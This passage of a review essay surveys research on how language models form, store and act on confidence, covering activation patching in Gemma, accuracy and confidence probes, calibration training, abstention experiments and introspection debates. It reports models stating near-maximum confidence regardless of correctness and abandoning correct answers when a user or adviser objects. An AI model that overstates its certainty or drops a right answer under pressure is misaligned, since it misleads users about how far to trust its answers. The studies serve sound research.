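The evidence so far doesn't rule out that the line break stores only the content of the answer and that later layers compute confidence from it. To test this, the researchers ran a swap experiment, copying the line-break activations from one question's run into another's while leaving the second question and its answer in place. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and activations from a high-rated answer raised the rating of a low-rated one. Both shifts peaked in layer 26 and were larger than the disruption from copying between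 two answers with similar ratings. So the line break stores something that correlates with confidence, but it might be a cue used to compute confidence rather than the result. For instance, if low-rated answers tend to be obscure names, copying a stored trace of obscurity would shift the ratings in the same way.

Finally, the researchers traced how information reached the rating by blocking attention between particular positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. This is strong evidence against the simplest on-demand hypothesis, in which the model works out the rating at the colon. In a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the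 line break to the answer changed about 20%, peaking in layers 22 to 28.

The information thus passes from the answer tokens to the line break in layers numbered in the 20s, out of 62, and reaches the final colon in the 30s. In the longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending directly to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them. The researchers also used this prompt to test how much information bypasses the line break. When they blocked all later positions from attending to the answer tokens, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to the answer tokens, 40% still changed.

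Kumaran and colleagues found the same general pattern in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They also tested Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping at the position after the answer also worked in this model, but noising had no effect. Using probes, they found that information about confidence built up through the reasoning text, so the final position could probably draw on that text when noise made the position after the answer unusable. Likewise, a person who has thought for a minute may have several grounds for confidence, each sufficient on its own.

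### Whether the rating is a separate evaluation

On a first-order account, stated confidence should follow the token probabilities closely. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. A regression on all six together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%:

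$$R^2_{\text{unique}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{probabilities}}=0.48-0.10=0.38$$

The 10% looks larger given how unstable the ratings are. When the model rated the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt, one set of ratings accounted for only about 40% of the variance in the other. The 38% also comes from layer 40, where it was highest. Most of the retrieval at the final colon has already happened by that layer, so some of the information the regression picks up may never affect the rating.

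The interventions give more direct evidence of a separate evaluation. Steering, patching and noising at the last position before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. But the model computes the probabilities for later tokens at positions inside the answer, so this result doesn't rule out a readout from those probabilities.

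Kumaran and colleagues infer from these results that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in line with a second-order account. But the variance that token probabilities leave unexplained could equally reflect a systematic bias. For the hypothetical model whose stated confidence depends on the length of the question, a probe would predict the ratings almost perfectly from the model's activations, and token probabilities would explain very little of them, yet the model would not be evaluating its answers at all.

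Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. If the additional information were mostly good self-evaluation, one would expect stated confidence to do better. The ten-step scale may discard some useful information, so the internal evaluation could be better than the stated confidence suggests, but this comparison gives no reason to think so.

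Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a second-order account in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. Among the wrong answers, the confidence it had stated earlier predicted which it would reject, with an AUROC of 0.74. Token probability was no better than chance, at 0.48. The software had always picked the most probable token when generating the answers, so a simple readout of those probabilities would have given the model no grounds for rejecting any of them.

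Stated confidence and the yes-or-no verdict are both judgments of a finished answer, and a shared bias could make them agree. But bias alone wouldn't explain why the model rejected wrong answers so much more often than right ones. Its accuracy also rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it answered a second time, and the gain wasn't due to luck in sampling, because the software made no random choices. The evaluation therefore seems to use some knowledge that the first answer did not. The last answer token and the line break appear to hold overlapping copies of this knowledge. Averaging out the line break alone left the verdicts unchanged, while averaging out the last answer token disrupted them a lot, and averaging out both disrupted them even more in some layers.

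The most direct test of what stated confidence adds to token probability gave a less favourable result. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used multiple-choice questions and removed from stated confidence everything that calibrated token probability could predict. The remainder was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, though it still predicted whether the model would later keep its answer. When Kumaran used all the measures together to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for between 42% and 87% of what they could explain, depending on the model and the questions, while stated confidence typically added about 2%.

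The question format may explain part of the difference from the trivia results. When a model answers by choosing a lettered option, the token probability doesn't include uncertainty about wording, so a separate evaluation has less to add.

The evidence that Gemma evaluates its answer separately is fairly strong, and a second-order account doesn't require that evaluation to be good. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluation seems to add little about the truth of the answer that token probability doesn't already show. In terms of the confidence role, the stored state clearly belongs to the answer and feeds the report, but it is doubtful whether it responds to evidence for and against the answer.

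### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar looked for directions in the activations of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that correspond to accuracy and stated confidence. To measure accuracy, they had a model attempt each question 50 times and took the share of right answers. They trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt didn't mention confidence.

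Miao and Ungar trained a second probe on a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it. This probe predicted the stated rating even better. Each probe's weights on the activations define a direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean they coincide and 0 would mean they are at right angles. They conclude that the model has good information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

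Orthogonal weights don't establish this by themselves. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers at each position, and in a space that large, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two probes can also have orthogonal weights and still give nearly the same readings. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the activations, $\Sigma$ their covariance across questions, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ the weights of the accuracy and confidence probes. The correlation between the two readings is

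$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{h},\,\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{h})=\frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{a})(\mathbf{c}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{c})}}$$

The cosine between two probes' weight vectors leaves out $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations. If there are only two activations, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and each probe reads one of them, the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, but the probes' readings correlate at 0.9.

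Miao and Ungar were aware of the problem and ran checks more informative than the cosine. They found ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, instead of one. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power, and the accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence. The best-matched combinations of the two sets correlated at up to 0.40, so the sets are not completely separate. Still, stated confidence in these models has little to do with the information that best predicts their accuracy.

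Miao and Ungar steered the model's activations along the confidence direction but not along the accuracy direction. If the model used accuracy information at all when rating itself, steering along the accuracy direction should change the rating. They built their confidence vector by comparing runs on the same question under 11 different instructions, such as one that describes the model as "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities and another that tells it to trust its reasoning. The vector may therefore capture compliance with an instruction to sound more or less sure.

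They also found that the relation between accuracy and confidence depends on the task. For this comparison they used a different kind of direction, the difference between average activations in high and low cases. When the model only rated its confidence, the accuracy and confidence directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When the prompt asked it to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so a shift towards higher stated confidence went with a shift towards lower accuracy.

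Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort on hard problems push confidence up. Their prompt makes that explanation doubtful, because it tells the model to give the rating first and solve the problem afterwards. The activations they generally used also come from the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any reasoning. Preparing to solve a problem might have a similar effect, or the wording of the longer prompt might matter.

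This looks like a conflict with Kumaran and colleagues, who describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation. Much of it disappears once one compares the set-ups. Gemma rated an answer it could see, whereas the smaller models rated their chances before there was any answer. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to state confidence, treats these as different quantities. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ its answer and $c=1$ means that the answer is correct, they are

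$$P(c=1\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat{y})$$

A person's feeling of knowing estimates something close to the left-hand quantity, and final confidence estimates something close to the right-hand one. A model could report the first poorly and the second reasonably well. The models also differ in size and training. Miao and Ungar worked mostly with base models, while Gemma is an instruction-tuned chatbot.

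The findings are compatible. The experiments on Gemma show that stated confidence can have a definite internal source, but that source can still omit much of the available information about accuracy. Kumaran found a similar separation in Gemma at the position after the answer, where the direction for correctness was nearly orthogonal to the direction for whether the model would keep its answer. The remaining disagreement is over what to call the source. "Self-evaluation" fits insofar as the state belongs to a particular answer and affects later judgments of it, but the term implies more accuracy than these results support.

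### From the stored state to the words

A good internal evaluation can still produce a bad rating if the last step distorts it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. Their internal measures of uncertainty separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers do.

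In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise confidence ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took wrong answers that the models had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer, and focused on cases where this made high ratings much less likely. The difference came mostly from a few components in the middle and late layers, acting at the final position before the rating. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed about three quarters of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

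The choice of cases affects the interpretation, because a rating that drops when the correct answer replaces the model's own mistake is following the model's own answer. The components that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore carry a preference for that answer rather than a general tendency to sound sure.

Training can change this last step. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to its answer and its stated confidence $p$, giving it $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

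$$q(2p-p^2)+(1-q)(-p^2)=2pq-p^2$$

which is highest when $p=q$, so the best policy is to state the true probability. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended in high ratings. Afterwards wrong answers tended to get low ones, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy on the questions hardly changed.

Guo and colleagues conclude that training mainly sharpened a structure the model already had, because most of its activations changed little and the change was concentrated where it output the rating. This fits the idea that untrained models have usable information that they don't express in words. Two models with nearly the same internal evaluation could therefore state very different levels of confidence, as two people can when they use a rating scale differently.

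### Feeling of knowing before an answer

Some experiments have also looked for a counterpart of the feeling of knowing. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models, before they answered a question, whether they could answer it correctly. The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and called the result a functional feeling of knowing, without implying that the models feel anything.

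To find where the model forms this judgment, Fu and colleagues scrambled the subject of a question, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and checked which layers brought the original judgment back. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, recovery peaked at layers 20 and 21 under six different wordings of the request. Models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar peak about two thirds of the way through. Earlier work by Kevin Meng and colleagues had placed the recall of facts about one third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the judgment is about the model's knowledge and isn't part of recalling the fact.

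The gap is weaker evidence than it seems. When broken down by position, the late effect appeared mainly at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to output "yes" or "no". At the tokens of the question, the effect appeared in early and middle layers. Restoring activations at the output position in a late layer will bring back almost any behaviour, just as restoring them at the final colon brought back Gemma's ratings.

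A training experiment gives better evidence that a model can gain knowledge while getting worse at judging what it knows. When Fu and colleagues taught seven models new facts by ordinary fine-tuning, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the feeling of knowing became worse at separating questions they could answer from questions they couldn't. Qwen2.5-3B went from 39% to 51% correct, while its AUROC, which measures that separation, fell from 0.74 to 0.52, almost chance. The effect was less uniform than "six of seven" suggests, because the other five declines were only 0.02 to 0.04 and two of those models started near chance. In a separate run, however, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC also fell sharply, from 0.74 to 0.59.

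The models' errors included underconfidence as well as overconfidence. After learning the new facts, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly judged that it couldn't answer 39% of the questions it got right, up from 20%. Further training on the judgments themselves corrected the problem in every model. In Koriat's account of human memory, learning a fact should normally strengthen the feeling of knowing it, because the memory search then turns up more. Fine-tuning a model on answers doesn't seem to guarantee a similar effect.

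### Cues that affect models and people

If people infer their confidence from cues such as fluency and familiarity, a model's confidence could resemble theirs most closely by depending on similar cues. In the clearest test of familiarity, Fu and colleagues placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, excluding any text that contained the answer. They measured the feeling of knowing in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge whether it could answer.

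| Text before the question | Average feeling of knowing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 39.7% |

The related words are similar to "golf" and "par" in Reder's experiment. They raised the model's feeling of knowing only slightly, and accuracy also rose, so the increase was partly justified. Most of the difference between related and unrelated words arose because unrelated words sharply lowered the feeling of knowing. The incorrect sentences are more informative because they produced the highest feeling of knowing and the lowest accuracy.

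A second result fits Koriat's idea that whatever comes to mind, even if it is wrong, strengthens the feeling of knowing. Fu and colleagues took 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The feeling of knowing averaged 0.41 where the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where they nearly all agreed. Neither test included an untrained model for comparison, so the training may have created this sensitivity to cues. Both tests also concern a judgment made before the answer, which chatbots don't usually report.

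Token probability, the nearest thing to a measure of fluency for a finished answer, explained about 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings. Speed explained even less of the variance in how right students' answers to syllogisms felt, so the low figure for Gemma does not by itself rule out fluency as an important cue. The stronger evidence in people comes from experiments that manipulated ease directly. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Miao and Ungar ran an equivalent experiment.

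In Kim and Kang's experiment, models stated higher confidence in a correct answer when it was given in its standard form. That form matched the model's own wording in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative form, so the models may have rated an answer higher because it was the one they would most readily have produced themselves. But standard names are also clearer and more common in training text, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On questions the models had got wrong, they gave their own mistake 4.4 percentage points more confidence than another model's mistake, and about as much as the correct answer. They may prefer their own output, or the false belief that led to the mistake may also have raised their confidence in it.

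None of these studies tested familiarity the way Reder and Ritter did with arithmetic problems. A comparable experiment could fine-tune a model on text that mentions an obscure film many times but never names its director. If the model then stated more confidence in a wrong director than it had before, its confidence would depend on familiarity, as a person's feeling of knowing does.

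## What confidence makes a model do

People use confidence to decide what to do next. In a quiz, someone who feels sure that David Fincher directed Fight Club gives that answer. Someone less sure may pass, look it up, ask a friend or switch to another name. A state that had none of these effects would fail condition $E$ of the confidence role, even if it met the other three.

Suppose a company added a separate program to its chatbot that printed a well-calibrated percentage chance that each answer was correct, and nothing else in the system used that percentage. It might help readers, but the chatbot would answer, hedge and back down exactly as before. The percentage would therefore not express any confidence of the chatbot's own, even though it predicted the chatbot's accuracy well.

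A person can be sure of something and never act on it, as when a quiz contestant knows the answer but another team buzzes first. The role requires only a tendency to act, so a fair test gives the model a choice and checks whether its confidence affects what it chooses. The test also has to separate the effects of the state from the effects of the words. If "I'm only 40% sure" already appears in the conversation, the model may hedge afterwards simply because such text usually continues with hedging. The main experiments avoid this by asking for the rating in a separate run, so the model doesn't see it when choosing.

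### Answering or abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, adapted a type of experiment in which monkeys could take a small guaranteed reward instead of judging the direction of moving dots. Their four-phase experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

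In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers adjusted the temperature to improve calibration and recorded the token probability of the chosen option, which they call calibrated confidence. In a separate run, they asked each model to rate the answer on a ten-step scale. Most of their analysis uses calibrated confidence.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o took it on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. To find out what made a model abstain, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

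$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}}$$

where $C$ is the token probability from Phase 1 and $D$ measures how easy the question is, as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered it correctly. The fitted numbers $\beta_0$, $\beta_C$ and $\beta_D$ show how abstention depends on each. With confidence as the only predictor, $\beta_0$ was 2.75 and $\beta_C$ was −4.87 for GPT-4o, which gives a 78% chance of abstaining at 30% confidence and a 16% chance at 90%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the topic and wording of the question, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

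The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

$$C_{50}=-\frac{\beta_0+\beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

Kumaran and colleagues put GPT-4o's threshold at about 77% for a question of average difficulty. This figure is uncertain, because the coefficients with confidence as the only predictor give a threshold of 2.75/4.87, or 56%, and adding a predictor as weak as difficulty should hardly change that. The thresholds for the other models were about 38% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. Two models with the same confidence may therefore act differently, as a cautious person and a bold person do.

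The Phase 2 instructions said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct option. A model that chose 5 may therefore have been answering "none of these" rather than abstaining.

Phase 4 removed this ambiguity. The prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be correct, give the answer if the probability was above $T$%, and otherwise output 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100. Both the instructed threshold and the confidence measured in Phase 1 affected what the models did. For GPT-4o, leaving aside a small effect of difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and to ask for advice was

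$$T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6$$

with $C$ in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would have reached that point at 80%. GPT-4o was much more cautious than the prompt required. DeepSeek came closer, at about 76%. Gemma at first almost ignored the instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. So confidence influenced all four models, but their ability to apply a stated rule to it varied a good deal.

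Stated confidence also predicted abstention, independently of token probability. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, after the researchers controlled for other features of the questions, pseudo-R² (a measure of fit between 0 and 1) was 0.153 with token probability, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both. Each measure improved the predictions for every model in both phases, although stated confidence added very little for DeepSeek in Phase 4. This is surprising because GPT-4o's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 against 0.75 for token probability. The stated confidence came from a separate run, so it could not have caused the abstention, but something that influenced one probably influenced the other.

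### Raising and lowering confidence

Confidence could predict abstention only because something else causes both. In Phase 3 the researchers therefore steered Gemma's confidence on 500 questions that also offered the fifth option. Gemma abstained on about 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if it had become more willing to guess.

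Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. Their main variable was

$$M=\Delta\max(C_1,C_2,C_3,C_4)-\Delta C_5$$

where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the probabilities of the four answers, $C_5$ is the probability of abstaining, and $\Delta$ means the change from the run without steering. One unit of steering raised $M$ by 0.11, and one unit of $M$ changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives about −0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by moving confidence from abstaining to the answers.

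The mediation analysis adds very little to the steering result. Gemma always output the most probable option, so it abstained whenever $C_5$ was higher than the other four probabilities. Anything that made it abstain more had to change the gap between $C_5$ and the highest of those four, and $M$ measures the change in that gap. A vector that only made the model less likely to output the digit 5 would also appear to work by redistributing confidence.

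The steering result does not depend on this analysis, but it has a related weakness. To build the vector, the researchers contrasted 25 questions on which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining (64% versus 12% on average) with 25 on which the two were close (29% versus 27%). The vector may therefore combine confidence in an answer with a tendency not to abstain.

Kumaran partly fixed this in a later experiment with Gemma 4 31B. The steering vector contrasted 100 answers that the model had rated as high confidence with 100 it had rated as low, using activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran then removed the part of the vector that overlapped with a similar vector for token probability. Steering towards low confidence with the remainder still made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because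 Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. The experiment is better evidence than the mediation analysis that a state connected with stated confidence influences whether the model abstains.

### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran's experiment also compared how well stated confidence predicts behaviour with how well it predicts the truth. Eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning first, answered questions and rated their answers. Each model later saw its own answer and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The comparison uses the difference

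$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

which averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. For token probability the average difference was close to zero.

A positive difference is unsurprising by itself. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, however well or poorly it predicts correctness. A more informative result is that the part of stated confidence unrelated to token probability still predicted the model's choice but hardly predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore interprets stated confidence largely as a readiness to commit to an answer.

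This readiness seems specific to the particular answer. A probe on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.68 for a probe at the end of the question. Correctness was much harder to predict from the activations just after the answer, with an AUROC of 0.66.

The model's state affects behaviour as confidence would, but it responds only weakly to whether the answer is true. If it didn't respond to evidence at all, "boldness" would be a better word for it than "confidence", but it does respond somewhat. Human confidence may be similar. Kumaran points out that experiments on people usually show that confidence guides behaviour but don't compare this with how well the same ratings track correctness. On hard reasoning problems, people's confidence can be unrelated to their accuracy and still affect how long they think.

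### Detecting and correcting errors

Confident people behave differently from unsure ones when they can revise an answer, as well as when they can abstain. In Kumaran and colleagues' study of error correction, Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and then answered each question again. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers, and these tended to have lower confidence ratings than the wrong answers it endorsed.

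Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had endorsed. But because it had endorsed 68% of its errors, more than a third of the wrong answers it changed were ones it had just called correct.

When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had rejected the first. Its stated confidence didn't predict which replacements would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe at the line break after the answer did slightly better, at 0.61. Similarly, people can often tell that a name is wrong but can't think of the right one.

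An intervention gives some evidence that the state behind Gemma's confidence rating also contributes to its verdict on whether an answer is right. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, reducing d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss. Gemma also uses the line break when it rates its confidence. However, the experiment measured only the verdict, which is itself a kind of report. It didn't test whether restoring these activations would also restore the tendency to revise wrong answers.

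### Changing an answer after advice

Chatbots can stick to a wrong answer in one conversation and abandon a right one in another as soon as the user objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same model can do both. Their preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, later became a journal article, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026).

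In the preprint's main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice attributed to a fictional second language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, opposed it or was missing. The researchers either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence by calibrated token probability rather than by asking Gemma for a rating.

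Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even. It changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its answer with the wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when the displayed answer was its own.

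*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar bias in six open models. The models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user.

Advice had the opposite effect. If Gemma's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, probability theory gives the confidence it should have afterwards:

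$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

If Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. But when Gemma couldn't see its initial answer, opposing advice shifted its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. A shift that large would lower confidence from 80% to about 37% and reverse the choice. Supporting advice shifted confidence only 1.1 times as much as it should have.

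On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so the formula leaves $p$ unchanged. Yet when Gemma couldn't see its own answer, it switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With a 70% accurate adviser, that threshold was 96%.

Gemma still changed its answer less often when it had been more confident at first, just as people's confidence predicts their later changes of mind. Gemma differed from the ideal in how much weight it gave to seeing its own answer and to disagreement. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer and sees it change therefore learns little about how confident the chatbot was.

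### Effects that people have and models may lack

So far, the evidence concerns models that abstain, reject an answer or change it. In people, confidence also affects effort. Someone whose first answer feels wrong spends longer rethinking it. A standard model does the same amount of computation for every token, though one that writes out its reasoning can produce more text when unsure. Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such models may have learned to use the signal behind error detection to decide when to backtrack. In Phase 4 of the abstention study, the models could ask for advice but never received any, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used it well.

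It is also uncertain whether one state produces all these effects in models. The experiments on abstention and advice relied mainly on token probability, while the experiment on error correction relied mainly on stated confidence. In Gemma 3, the directions for these two measures were closely aligned (cosine about 0.80) at the layer where Kumaran could best predict abstention. In the corresponding layers of Gemma 4, the cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48. A single steering vector that changed a model's stated confidence, how often it abstained and how well it resisted bad advice would be much stronger evidence for a shared state than separate correlations with each.

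The largest difference may be in how long the effects last. People who are unsure of one choice adjust how they trade speed against accuracy on the next. Confidence also affects what they study. Liu and colleagues describe research in which students who overestimated their abilities prepared too little, while underconfident students could spend their effort inefficiently. The experiments on models treated each question separately, so they could not detect such effects. In a Carnegie Mellon study described in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, people adjusted their confidence after doing badly on tasks such as trivia and a drawing game, but four language models did not.

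Part of the reason may be that developers normally keep a model's weights, the numbers set during training, fixed while people use it. A person who passed on the question about Fight Club may look up the director that evening and know the answer next time. A model that abstained will be no better able to answer in a new conversation, unless its software has saved a note.

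## Whether a model's report is about its own state

A model that answers "Canberra" and states 95% confidence could have produced the number in any of three ways. It may have used a signal in its present state of how well it knows this answer. It may have used a general estimate that questions about capital cities are easy for any chatbot. Or it may have imitated the people in its training text, who usually sound sure when they name a capital. The model is reporting its own confidence only if the number comes from its present state.

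Researchers can try to separate these sources by altering a model's activations without changing the text. If the stated confidence then changes, the text alone doesn't determine it. But the altered activations might carry an estimate of difficulty or a tendency to express high confidence, so researchers also need to compare models. Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong are useful for this, because a general estimate of difficulty would be the same for both models. If a model's confidence predicts its own success on these questions better than another model's confidence does, that confidence must depend on something specific to the model.

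### A causal definition of introspection

Introspection usually means a person's capacity to know their own current mental states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition for models, under which a model's report about itself counts as introspective if the report is true of some state or mechanism inside the model and that state or mechanism helped to cause it. The definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or to know its states in a way that nobody else can.

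Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two cases. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The response listed steps such as brainstorming and revision. It also included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work, so the report was not introspective.

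The second case concerns temperature, a setting that a model cannot access directly. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgment. They chose the examples to clarify the concept and did not measure how often such judgments are right.

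They suggest that a model could assess its uncertainty in a similar way, by producing several answers that the user doesn't see and checking how similar they are. If a chatbot found that nine of its ten answers were "Canberra" and therefore stated 90% confidence, the statement would be introspective by their definition.

### The objection from privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and their body temperature caused the reading, but hardly anyone would call this introspection. The person lacks privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have.

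Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A chatbot that samples ten of its own answers fails this test, because a user could do the same thing with no more computation.

They also repeated the temperature experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking them for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always judged their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

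People may not have privileged access to their own states either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, distinguish theories on which people inspect their own mental states from theories on which they infer them, much as they infer the states of others. Comșa and Shanahan's definition fits the inferential theories. But inference can use private evidence. Someone who feels sure because "David Fincher" came to mind easily has inferred their confidence from a cue that nobody else could observe directly. The equivalent for a model would be an inference from activations that leave no trace in the text, whereas the temperature judgments used only the text.

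A better reply is that a report can be about a state without privileged access to it. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever is still talking about their own fever. The confidence role requires the state to cause the report, and the state still does so when it acts through visible text. But a report that relies on visible text is less like a person's "this feels right", and less useful to anyone who could read the same text.

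Experiments that remove clues from the text have so far given little evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues re-examined a task in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. When the labels no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations. None could do so reliably. This experiment tests control over a state, which may be harder than reporting one.

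### Four criteria and injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a stricter definition with four criteria:

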